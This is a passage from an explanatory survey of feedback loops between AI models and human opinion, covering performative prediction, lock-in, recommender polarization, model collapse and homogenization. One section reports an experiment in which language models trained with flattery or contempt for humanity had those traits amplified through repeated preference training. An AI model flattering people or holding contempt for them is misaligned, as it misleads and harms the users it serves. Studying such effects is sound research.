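So far the population has reacted only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data also depend on the population's previous state. In one of its examples, several groups receive information at different speeds. The first responds to the current model, the second to the one before it, and so on, so some people are always adapting to a model that the developer has already replaced. In another, only a fixed fraction of the population's distribution adjusts in each round.

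In the running example, partial adjustment makes the first effect smaller but longer lasting. The table shows support after each round when support starts at 60% and the first report is 80%.

| Round | Everyone responds at once | Half respond in each round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 64% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 60.5% | 61.4% |

Each round of retraining removes 60% of the remaining shift in opinion when everyone responds at once, but only 30% when half do. From the third round on, more of the original exaggeration is left when only half respond than when everyone does.

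Memory can also prevent convergence. Brown and colleagues give an example in which the next outcome is 1 + ε·(previous outcome) + ε·(prediction). The developer fits the prediction to the previous outcome, so that outcome enters the sum twice, and retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2. Without the middle term, it would converge for any ε below 1. At ε = 0.6, the changes from one model to the next grow by 20% per round, whereas without the middle term they would shrink by 40%.

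Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the population would settle under any fixed model and the combined effect of memory and influence is small enough. It converges to a stable pair, meaning a model and a population that each stay the same as long as the other does. The developer can also wait for the population to settle before retraining each time. In the example with slow groups, waiting takes about as many rounds as ordinary retraining but requires fewer new models.

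### Several models at once

When several companies' models influence the same people, each company trains on data that its competitors have helped to shape. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to this setting and showed that repeated retraining can still reach a stable equilibrium. The condition is that the square root of the sum of (εβ/γ)² over all learners is below 1. Each additional learner makes this harder to satisfy.

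*The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a less demanding condition that accounts for which learners affect which others. It uses a matrix whose entries measure how far a change in one learner's model can move another learner's best response. Retraining converges if the matrix's spectral radius, the long-run factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance each round, is below 1. Suppose four models form a ring in which each affects only the next one's data, with strength 0.8. The older condition gives 0.8 × √4 = 1.6, which doesn't guarantee convergence, but the spectral radius is 0.8, so retraining converges. For values above 1, the paper constructs systems in which learners who see only their own data keep accumulating losses at a steady rate, whatever retraining rule they use. The proof of this result covers a limited period, which is longer the closer the spectral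 radius is to 1.

In the opinion example, two chatbots with an influence of 0.4 each have a combined influence of 0.8, leaving a weight of 0.2 for people's baseline views. If both start by reporting 80%, they need 14 rounds to come within one percentage point of 60%, compared with 4 for a single chatbot. Retraining can therefore settle slowly even when each company considers its own influence moderate. But the gap between the reports and 60% cannot grow as long as people average the reports with their own views, because the weights on the reports then add up to at most 1.

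Self-negating forecasts can fail to settle down when several models influence the same population, even if each model would settle down on its own. If three navigation apps each have an influence of −0.4, their combined influence is −1.2. Each round of retraining then reverses the error and makes it 20% larger, so the forecasts swing more and more widely between the two roads. Smaller steps prevent this. If each app moves only halfway from its old forecast to the new data, the error shrinks to a tenth of its size in every round.

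In *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, Piliouras and Yu (2022) study the self-negating case with learners that adjust their models gradually. If the steps are small enough relative to the learners' total influence, the models converge to a point that is both stable and optimal. For any fixed step size, however, some settings become chaotic in a formal sense when the total influence is large enough. There are then infinitely many starting points for which the paths from any two repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. New learners add to the total influence, so their entry alone can make a market unpredictable.

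This chaos result does not apply when opinion moves toward the model's report, because the influence then has the opposite sign. Smaller steps would not help either if this self-fulfilling influence were above 1. The data would then always lie further from the stable point than the report does, so even a small step toward the data would move the report away from the stable point.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* also shows that if several learners each use a no-regret algorithm, their joint history is approximately stable, regardless of how many learners there are or how strongly they influence the data.

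### Does opinion contain a stable signal?

A video's quality plausibly exists independently of the ranking. In the running example, the baseline b is the signal that is independent of the model, and it could come from personal experience, events, long-held values or conversations with people who do not use the model. This signal is probably stronger for some questions than for others. Bus passengers can compare a report about late buses with their own journeys, but few people have direct experience of a distant war. The theorems assume that such a signal exists but do not measure it.

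Where opinion contains a signal, retraining recovers what people would have thought without the model's influence, which may be false. When that influence is strong, retraining recovers even less. For a single yes-or-no question, the signal's direction shows only which side has the majority, and a ridge penalty would pull the model's report toward 50%. The method is more informative for a list of opinions, where it could preserve their relative popularity if the model influenced all of them equally.

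Retraining also needs a stable signal to settle down, and public opinion changes for reasons unrelated to any model. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat the data as a mixture of a part that responds to the model and a part that changes on its own. The second part makes convergence easier in one respect, because if it always supplies at least half of the data, the responsive part can be up to twice as sensitive as before. But the stable point now moves, and retraining can only follow it. They bound the total extra loss by an amount that grows with the distance the stable point travels. Retraining on recent data keeps the model nearly right when opinion drifts slowly but works poorly when opinion changes quickly.

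In the running example, the model also delays the change in opinion. If the baseline rises by one point per round, the report eventually trails it by 1.7 points, and because people give weight to the report, actual support trails by 0.7 points. If people gave the report more weight, with a = 0.9, the report would trail by 10 points and actual support by 9. Hardt proves that under such conditions the effect of retraining's starting point still fades, as long as the influence stays below the usual limit, but there may be no single stable point. If the signal repeats, as opinion might over an election cycle, the models eventually cycle too.

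A more serious problem arises if the model changes the baseline. People do not retain the views they would have held without the model, and an opinion they adopted from a chatbot last year may feel like their own this year. Suppose each new baseline is 90% the opinion people held in the previous round and 10% the original 60%. After a first report of 80%, support is 68%, and each later round removes 6% of the remaining excess over 60%, so halving the excess takes 12 rounds. The 10% weight on the original opinion is enough for convergence, as Hardt's theory predicts, but the first report affects opinion for a long time.

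If the new baseline consists entirely of the previous round's opinion, retraining settles down after a single round. Support rises to 68% after the first report, the next model correctly reports 68%, and people whose view is now 68% have no reason to change. The level at which support settles depends on what the first model happened to report.

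## When does the starting point decide where opinion ends up?

The first report can decide where support settles even when the baseline stays at 60%. It doesn't in the running example, because each extra point in the report adds 0.4 points of support, whether the report is near 10% or near 90%. But people may respond more than proportionally to an apparent majority, perhaps because they take it as a sign that the view is right or want to fit in.

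### An S-shaped response

Suppose the model reports that a share r of people hold the view, and the share who then hold it is

0.12 + 0.8·g(r), with g(r) = r²/(r² + (1 − r)²).

The 0.12 is the 60% baseline multiplied by its weight of 0.2. The other 0.8 of the weight goes to g(r), which squares the odds and so exaggerates the lead of whichever side is ahead. A report of 60% means odds of 3 to 2, which g turns into 9 to 4, or 69%. A report of 40% becomes 31%, and an even split stays even. The graph of g is an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle.

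As before, a stable report has to match the support it produces, which happens at about 14%, 47% and 91%. Retraining ends up at 91% if the first report is above the middle value and at 14% if it is below. It stays at the middle value only if the first report equals it exactly.

| Support after | First report 45% | First report 48% | First report 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 report | 44% | 49% | 67% |
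| 2 reports | 43% | 50% | 77% |
| 4 reports | 37% | 55% | 90% |
| 6 reports | 28% | 68% | 91% |
| 8 reports | 18% | 86% | 91% |
| 10 reports | 15% | 91% | 91% |

First reports of 45% and 48% lead to outcomes 77 points apart. A first report could fall below the 47% threshold by chance. If true support is 60%, a random survey of 50 people would find support that low about 3% of the time. A more likely cause of a low first report is training text written mostly by opponents of the view.

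Opinion moves away from the baseline even when the first report is accurate. A report of 60% raises support to 67%, and further retraining takes it to 91%. Once opinion has settled, survey results match the model's report exactly. The squared loss is 0.08 at 91% and 0.12 at 14%, both well below the 0.24 for accurately describing a public with 60% support. So the developer couldn't tell from a survey or the loss that opinion is far from where it would have been without the model.

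Opinion can have several stable points only if it responds strongly to the report. If two different reports both come true, support must differ between them by as much as the reports do, so somewhere in between it must rise by at least one point for each point in the report. In the S-shaped example, the steepest rise is 1.6 points, at a report of 50%. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues guarantees a single stable point when the steepest rise is below 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply here. If people gave g(r) a weight of only 0.4, the steepest rise would be 0.8, and retraining would end near 70% from any first report. The lower stable point appears only when the weight exceeds about two-thirds.

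That is a lot of influence for one model, although it includes indirect effects, such as people repeating what they heard to others. A developer could measure the direct effect by telling randomly chosen groups different numbers. If one group heard 45% and another 55%, their support would differ by 4 points in the running example and by 16 points in the S-shaped one.

### When new evidence stops changing opinion

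Lock-in is when one set of beliefs dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. The S-shaped example shows how this can happen. Suppose support for a view has settled at 14%, and events then make the view more convincing, so that 85% of people would hold it without the model. After retraining, support is still only 25%.

The lower resting point disappears once the baseline passes about 88%, and retraining then takes support to about 98%. If the baseline later falls back to 60%, support settles at 91% instead of returning to 14%. The level of support at a 60% baseline therefore depends on what happened earlier.

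### Counting the same evidence twice

An undecided person who counts the same evidence twice squares the odds, just as g does. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) argues that people and AI systems make this mistake together, and that it can lock a population into a false belief.

Their model has N agents, one AI and N − 1 people, that try to estimate an unknown number, such as the average delay of a city's buses. In each round, every person makes a new measurement with random error and averages it with their earlier ones. Their confidence, which is the inverse of the estimate's variance, rises by one unit per measurement. The AI combines everyone's current beliefs, giving more weight to confident people. Its own confidence is the sum of theirs multiplied by λ1, its trust in people. Each person then combines their own measurements with the AI's estimate, which they weight by the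 AI's confidence multiplied by λ2, their trust in the AI.

Adding up confidence is correct if the sources are independent, but here they are not. The AI's estimate already contains each person's earlier belief, so people who treat it as a second opinion partly count their own opinion twice. The AI repeats the error in the next round by treating their updated beliefs as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues see a parallel in practice, where users treat chatbots as neutral third parties and developers train on human feedback as if no model had influenced it.

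Suppose there are 100 people and both trust levels are 0.2. After the first measurement, each person has one unit of confidence. The AI collects 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each person adopts 0.2 × 20 = 4 of them. These 4 units become 16 after the next exchange, then 64, then 256, although the 100 original measurements contain only 100 units of evidence in total.

Each exchange multiplies borrowed confidence by (N − 1)·λ1·λ2, which is 4 here. If this factor is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially, while each person's own measurements add only one unit per round. New measurements soon have almost no weight, and with probability 1, beliefs settle on a false value. If the factor is 1 or less, beliefs converge to the truth. Qiu and colleagues checked this by running 15 simulations at each of several values of the factor. At 0.9 the group approached the truth, and at 1.1 every run ended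 at a false value. They also extend the result to trust that varies between people and changes slowly over time.

The theorem proves that the group ends up wrong and overconfident, but the error can be small. With 100 people and trust levels of 0.2, the first two rounds of measurements receive three-quarters of the final weight. Those rounds contain 200 measurements, so if their errors are independent, the final error is typically about 6% of the error in a single measurement. The group would end up far from the truth only if the early evidence misled most people in the same direction.

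With 100 people, both trust levels need only exceed 0.1 for lock-in, and with more people they could be lower still. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give less trust to each member of a larger group, so a poll of 5 million may influence a reader less than a talk with five friends. Lock-in also depends on whether the AI adds up people's confidence or averages it. If the AI gave all 100 people together the weight of one person, λ1 would be 0.01, and lock-in would require λ2 to exceed 1, meaning that people trust the AI more than themselves.

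### One hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, in place of people. They gave these agents opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView on four topics: whether American public debate has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. Another copy of the model played an authority that read the group's opinions and responded with its own. The agents then updated their views, and GPT-4.1 placed each view on a scale from 0 to 1.

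On all four topics, the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In the Ginsburg discussion, opinions started in two camps with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9.

The instructions may explain much of this result. The researchers told the agents that the authority had expertise, required them to take an unambiguous stance, and forbade them to answer that the issue was complex. Because the same language model played every role, the group may also have converged on that model's leaning.

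The simulation shows agents agreeing on extreme views, but they received no new evidence while it ran, so it doesn't test whether evidence could change those views. Qiu and colleagues want future simulations to include such evidence. They also name forces that could prevent lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human data, and say it is an open question how these forces interact with the loop.

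### Recommenders that split opinion

A platform can create several resting points for opinion even if its users respond linearly. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models one reader of a news site whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. In one setting, the reader's new opinion is 15% their original view, 70% their current opinion and 15% the position of the latest article, which is either +1 or −1. The reader is more likely to click on articles they agree with. The site recommends the side with the higher click rate so far 95% of the time, and the other side 5% of the time.

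If the reader's original view is 0.3, their opinion can settle around either 0.6 or −0.3, whereas a random mix of articles would leave it around 0.15. Rossi and colleagues show simulated runs with both outcomes for this reader. One run began with mostly negative articles and ended with mostly positive ones, so an early lead does not always decide the outcome.

It is hard for the site to leave the negative outcome by learning from its own data. When the reader's opinion is −0.3, they click on 65% of negative articles and only 35% of positive ones, so the site keeps recommending negative articles. Its overall click rate is then 63.5%, but it would be 77% if the reader's opinion were 0.6. The negative outcome is therefore stable but not optimal, even by the site's own measure, click rate.

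More randomness can remove the negative outcome, but it reduces clicks. For this reader, the site would have to recommend the less successful side at least 35% of the time, which would lower the click rate from 77% to 54.5%. With these weights, an original view above 0.9 or below −0.9 also leaves only one possible outcome. Rossi and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out friends and other sources of influence on the reader.

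When people have no lasting original view, even a slight initial leaning can decide the outcome. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) assume that people move toward content they like and away from content they dislike. They prove that if a platform recommends the same item repeatedly, a user who likes it slightly at first ends up liking it completely, while one who dislikes it slightly ends up completely opposed. For example, if each recommendation moves the user by 10% of their current liking for the item, that liking rises from 0.1 to 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 32 recommendations. A high rating is then poor evidence that the platform found what the user originally wanted. But they also show that a platform with varied enough content can choose a mix that leaves preferences almost unchanged.

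Creators also adapt to their audiences. In Lin, Jin and colleagues' *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (2024), creators and users both move toward what suits them. If every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and neither side changes too quickly, almost every starting state eventually leads to consensus or to two opposite camps. The proof shows that some sequence of recommendations, with positive probability, leads to one of these outcomes. Given enough time, such a sequence will occur, and no later recommendation can undo the outcome.

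Random recommendations therefore have opposite effects in the two models. In Rossi and colleagues' model, they moderate opinion because the reader's original view keeps pulling the reader back. In Lin and colleagues' model, no original view pulls anyone back, so occasional exposure to everyone gradually draws users and creators into the same one or two camps. Lin and colleagues find that recommending only the few most relevant creators to each user can let more camps survive.

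### The same songs in separate worlds

Nobody can rerun an ordinary market to see whether a hit would become a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, approximated this by building a music website, the Music Lab, and randomly dividing its visitors into separate worlds. Over two experiments, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, about 1,400 people saw nothing about others' choices. The rest were split among eight worlds of about 700 people each and saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song.

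Every world began with zero downloads, but different songs became popular in different worlds. To measure how much groups of this size would differ by chance, the researchers repeatedly split the independent participants into two random halves. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between these halves. Success was also more unequal in all eight worlds than among independent participants.

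Both effects were larger in the second experiment, where the website listed songs by popularity instead of in random positions. Stronger social influence may be the reason, but the comparison between experiments is less reliable because the researchers recruited the two sets of participants differently, and 36% were women in the first experiment compared with 74% in the second. The comparison between the worlds and the independent group doesn't have this problem because the researchers assigned people to them at random. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, later found similar results with 2,930 mostly older participants.

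The starting point only partly decided how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent participants. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

It is also uncertain whether the differences between worlds would have lasted. Early downloads stayed in the counts, so the worlds might have been converging slowly toward the same ranking. The researchers' measures of inequality and unpredictability stayed fairly steady as more people took part, so rapid convergence is unlikely. But each person took part only once, and nobody retrained a model on the results. The experiment shows that real people can turn small early differences into large ones, at least in music, where people risk little by following the crowd.

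### Why retraining sometimes finds a stable signal

Hardt proved that retraining can recover a stable signal even when the model's influence is very strong, as long as it is linear. In the S-shaped example, the baseline is a stable signal, but retraining ends far from it because the response is not linear.

Linearity has to hold for the platform as well as for its users. In Rossi and colleagues' model, the reader responds linearly to articles, but there are two possible outcomes because the site switches most of its recommendations to whichever side is ahead. Many real rankings work similarly, since a tiny difference in predicted watch time can decide which video gets the top position and most of the views.

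Hardt's result also depends on a signal from outside the loop. In Rossi and colleagues' model, that signal is the reader's original view, which limits how far their opinion can move. The users in the models of Dean and Morgenstern and of Lin and colleagues have no such signal, so there is no original preference for retraining to return to.

In Qiu and colleagues' model, the starting point can affect where opinion ends up even though the response is linear and the outside signal is fixed. Each belief is a weighted average, and people keep measuring a truth that never changes. The baseline in the running example has a weight of 0.6 in every round, but in this model the weight of new measurements shrinks toward zero because agents mistake opinions fed back to them for new evidence.

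Whether people make this mistake may depend on how a model presents its answers. A report that 60% of people hold a view is clearly a summary of opinion, so readers can allow for the chance that it might include their own. When a chatbot presents the majority view as a fact, readers aren't told that it is a summary of opinion.

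## Does the loop make text and opinion more uniform?

A loop can settle on the right average and still reduce the variety of views around it. This loss of variety in a population's text, ideas or opinions is called homogenization, and it can happen in two ways. A model trained on text from earlier models can lose rare words and views, because every training set is a finite sample. A single model can also pull many people toward the same answer, even if it was trained only on human writing. Larger samples help preserve rare words, but they don't weaken the pull toward a shared answer.

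### Losing rare content through sampling

Suppose opinions on a numerical scale follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A model estimates the mean and variance from 100 values and then generates 100 new values, which are the next model's only training data. Each variance estimate is slightly too high or too low. These errors average out to zero, but they compound from round to round, so the variance tends to shrink. For example, a variance that rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next ends up at 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of its original value.

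As Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove, the variance goes to zero with probability 1. Knowing the true mean does not prevent this, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025). But the decline can be very slow. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, show that the expected standard deviation (the square root of the variance) shrinks geometrically, and that larger samples slow it down. For a single Gaussian, the numbers are as follows:

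| Values generated per round | Rounds until the expected standard deviation halves |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 25 |
| 100 | about 275 |
| 1,000 | about 2,770 |

Language models train on far larger samples than these, so *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) concludes that collapse from sampling alone could be very slow in practice.

Rare words are more easily lost than the overall spread. If a model reproduces word frequencies exactly, a word that occurs once in its training set has a 37% chance of being absent from an equally large sample of its output. The next model, trained on that sample, cannot bring the word back. For a word that occurs ten times, the chance of disappearing in one round is about 1 in 22,000. The same problem affects groups whose writing is rare online. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument by Jarvis and colleagues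 that speakers of low-resource languages and marginalized communities may experience collapse earlier and more severely than others.

Opinions can disappear in the same way. Suppose 60% of the answers in the first training set support a view, and each later model trains only on a sample of the previous model's answers. Shumailov and colleagues' argument for such cases implies that the answers eventually become unanimous, with a 60% chance that all of them support the view and a 40% chance that none do. With 1,000 answers per round, the expected variance of the answers halves in about 690 rounds.

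### Model collapse and the replies to it

Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degeneration over generations of models "model collapse". It starts with the loss of rare content and can end in a distribution that barely resembles the original. They tested it by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. Each model generated continuations of passages from the original dataset, and the next model trained on those continuations. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real test text, where higher perplexity means worse prediction. Without any of the original data, later models did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each training set included a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

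Finite samples and beam search both contributed to the narrowing in this experiment. The models wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and therefore tends to leave out unusual ones. Later models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but the output did not simply narrow, because they also produced some strange text that the first model would never have produced.

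In the most influential reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that most earlier studies discarded old data after each round, whereas text on the web accumulates. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The test error rose from round to round when each new batch of model-written stories replaced the previous data, but it stayed level or fell when the researchers added each batch to all the earlier data.

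Linear regression shows why it matters whether new data replace old data or are added to them. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of squared error, so the error after n rounds is n times the error after one. With accumulation, round i supplies only 1/i of the pool, so its noise adds only 1/i² as much squared error as the first round's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is 10 times its initial value with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

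Variety can be lost even when the error is limited. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, models trained on accumulated data still varied features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses. In their language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rather than people, had written the "real" stories.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that retraining is stable if every training set includes the original data, the first model is good enough, and the share of real data is large enough. Their proof allows at most one-third synthetic data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) extends it to any share, provided that the best available model fits the real data closely. In an experiment with images of faces, an equal mix of real and synthetic data gave about the same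 quality as real data alone.

An early language-model experiment had less encouraging results. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) trained models on logic expressions, whose correctness a program can check. The models' output remained correct but became less diverse. Fresh data slowed this decline but did not stop it.

Some of the fastest collapses may come from a software setting. Language models choose words partly at random, and a number called a seed fixes the random draws. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that vLLM, a program for running language models, gives every request in a batch the same draws if the batch uses one seeded configuration. Keeping that seed repeats the draws in every generation, which favors the same phrases each time. After three generations with repeated draws, one model began 46% of its samples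 with the same phrase, even when each request was then given its own seed. Without the repeated draws, five of the models they tested drifted slowly, as theory predicts. Three others became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high, so a high score does not prove that a model's text is coherent.

### How quickly fresh data correct an error

Hardt treats the language-model loop as another case in which retraining finds a stable signal. The signal is fresh human text, and the model influences the next training set by adding synthetic text to it. He assumes samples large enough that sampling error disappears. If a constant share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model and the rest is fresh human text, the model's error after t rounds is λ^t times its initial error.

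If developers keep all old data, the error shrinks much more slowly. Suppose they add r units of fresh text and g units of model-written text in each round. Hardt shows that the error then falls in proportion to

t^(−r/(r + g)),

where the exponent's size is the fresh share of each round's additions. The fresh text has less and less effect because each batch is a smaller part of a growing pool.

For example, suppose the first training set is skewed, so that 80% of the model's text on some question supports a view that only 60% of fresh human text supports. Let 10% of the new text be fresh in each round, and let the first training set be as large as each later addition. The remaining error, in percentage points, is:

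| Rounds | Only the latest model's text and fresh text | All old data kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 15.3 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 13.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0 | 10.4 |

These results are consistent with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who studied random errors from finite samples. Keeping old data averages out such errors, but it also preserves any bias in the first training set.

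With no fresh data and no sampling error, Hardt's model does not change. Training on model-written text can therefore cause narrowing only when combined with finite samples, imperfect training or some selection of the text. He also shows that the share of fresh data can shrink, as long as the shares add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not.

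Both formulas assume that the model has not influenced the fresh text, which is doubtful if the people who write it also use the model. In the running example, people give the model's report a weight of 0.4. If the remaining weight goes to their 60% baseline and 90% of the training text is synthetic, each round multiplies the error by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 instead of 0.9. After ten rounds, 10.8 points of error remain instead of 7.0.

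The result is worse if people's shifted views become their new baseline. The model and the public then both settle at about 77% support, even though a tenth of each training set is new human writing. The public has moved 17 points toward the model, and the model less than 3 points toward the public's original view.

Activity logs can also lose their independence when people let AI agents choose for them. *LLM Biases* (2026) studies recommenders that train on such logs. In its model, the long-run variety of recommendations depends on how much of the data reflects users' own preferences rather than choices they left to agents.

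### One answer for many people

The running example has so far followed only the share of people who hold a view. To see what happens to variety, let each person have a position x on a scale from 0 to 100. The model gives everyone the same answer m, and each person moves to

a·m + (1 − a)·x.

If the model answers with the average position, the average stays the same. But everyone's distance from it is multiplied by 1 − a, so the variance is multiplied by (1 − a)². With a = 0.4, the variance falls to 0.6² = 36% of its baseline value.

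| | Positions of five people | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 800 |
| After one answer | 36, 48, 60, 72, 84 | 288 |
| After three answers, if shifted views become the new starting views | 51.4, 55.7, 60, 64.3, 68.6 | 37 |

If people return to their own starting views before each new answer, the variance stays at 36% of baseline however often the developer retrains the model. If they keep their shifted views, the variance falls to 36% of its previous value in every round, so less than 1% of the original variance is left after five rounds.

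The model's answer of 60 is performatively stable, and a developer who tracks only average opinion will see no effect. Neither larger training sets nor training only on human text would help.

A model that answers with a position other than the average reduces the variance just as much but also moves the average. This case may be more realistic. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that language models pull people toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthy and socially advantaged populations, which the training data overrepresent, rather than toward a neutral center. The paper is a review that also covers observed homogenization among users.

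More varied answers would weaken the effect. If the model told each person the position of a randomly chosen member of the public, the variance would fall to 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of baseline instead of 36%. People would still become more alike because each would average their own view with someone else's. If the model repeated each person's view back to them, the variance would stay the same, but people would learn nothing about what others think.

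The calculation also assumes that everyone gives the model the same weight. If the two people at 20 and 100 ignored it, the variance would fall only to 87% of baseline, and the most extreme views would not change. New experiences can also restore some variety. If they add 10% of the original variance each round, the variance of opinion settles at about 16% of the original, even when people keep their shifted views.

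### Training on what people preferred

Selection can narrow a model's output even when samples are unlimited and people's opinions never change. The image generator Midjourney offers four images per request, and the JourneyDB dataset collects the ones users chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues study what happens when each new model trains on choices like these.

Suppose a model writes in two styles, A and B, equally often. Users see two answers at a time and pick A 60% of the time when the styles differ. If each new model trains on the answers users picked from the previous one, A's share rises to 55% after one round, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty, although users still pick B in 40% of the mixed pairs.

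Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They give each output a reward, a number for how much users like it, and assume that users are more likely to pick outputs with higher rewards. Repeated training on the picks moves the average reward toward the highest reward of any output the first model could produce, and shrinks the variance of the reward toward zero. If many outputs share the top reward, variety among them can survive.

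They illustrated this with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of images. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500 based on a reward. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the shares remained roughly even and the average reward still rose.

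People often disagree about what is good, and this can preserve variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), two groups with different preferences select the outputs. If the model generates very many candidates for each choice and each group cares little for the other's favorites, the model ends up producing both groups' favorites in roughly the groups' proportions, even without real data.

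The number of candidates matters a great deal. Suppose 60% of users always want style A and 40% always want style B, but they have to take whatever is on offer. The final mix is then:

| Answers shown per choice | Final share of A | Final share of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 68% | 32% |
| Very many | 60% | 40% |

When users are shown only two answers, those who want B often see two examples of A and have to pick one. Their forced choices count as support for A. This is a concern for chatbots because their preference data often comes from comparing two answers. A developer could avoid the problem by letting users reject both answers or by mixing in other data. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) shows that retraining can remain stable under varied and noisy preferences when the developer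 mixes in reference data.

Users' preferences may also move toward what the model already produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this feedback to the selection model. Without reference data, an output with a large enough initial advantage takes over completely, a form of lock-in. With enough reference data, the model and its users reach the same equilibrium from any starting point. But the paper's sensitivity bound guarantees this convergence only if synthetic data make up less than a sixth of each training set, and far less if slight preferences strongly affect which outputs users choose. The proof also treats the reference data as fixed, so it does not cover human text that changes with users' tastes.

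Selection that would be harmless for a single model may have unwanted effects when several models, such as those of different companies, train on one another's selected outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) examines this case.

Preference training already seems to narrow language models, even without a long feedback loop. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites evidence that alignment, the stage of training that adapts a model to human preferences, reduces the model's conceptual diversity. None of the models in the cited research was as diverse as a human population.

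In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated training strengthens such tendencies. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as flattery, superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity. They then trained each new model on its predecessor's output and used GPT-4o-mini to score the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later.

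Ordinary imitation rarely amplified the trait. When the models trained on documents written by their predecessors, only 12 of 270 runs did so. Small changes in the amount of data could reverse the result. In one test with chat answers, superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples of it but faded with 26. Models that amplified a trait usually wrote less coherently, and some ended up producing little but emojis.

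Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to favor chosen answers over rejected ones. Roe and colleagues kept training the same model each cycle, using its own recent answers as the chosen ones and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones. In many runs, the trait kept growing, sometimes to an extreme. Restarting each cycle from the initial model mostly prevented this. A developer who keeps updating one model on user preferences may therefore run a greater risk than one who restarts from an earlier version.

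The experiment involved no users. The researchers assumed that people would always prefer the newest model's answers, so the results show the effect of that preference but not how common it is. They also found that the models' word choices at first became less predictable as the trait grew. Answers can therefore become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in outlook, which a test of vocabulary alone would not detect.

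## What has been observed in real people?

Almost every study of the loop tests only one of its links: from a model to people, from people to training data, or from that data to a new model that influences people in turn. The evidence is best for the first link, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot or not.

### Persuasive conversations

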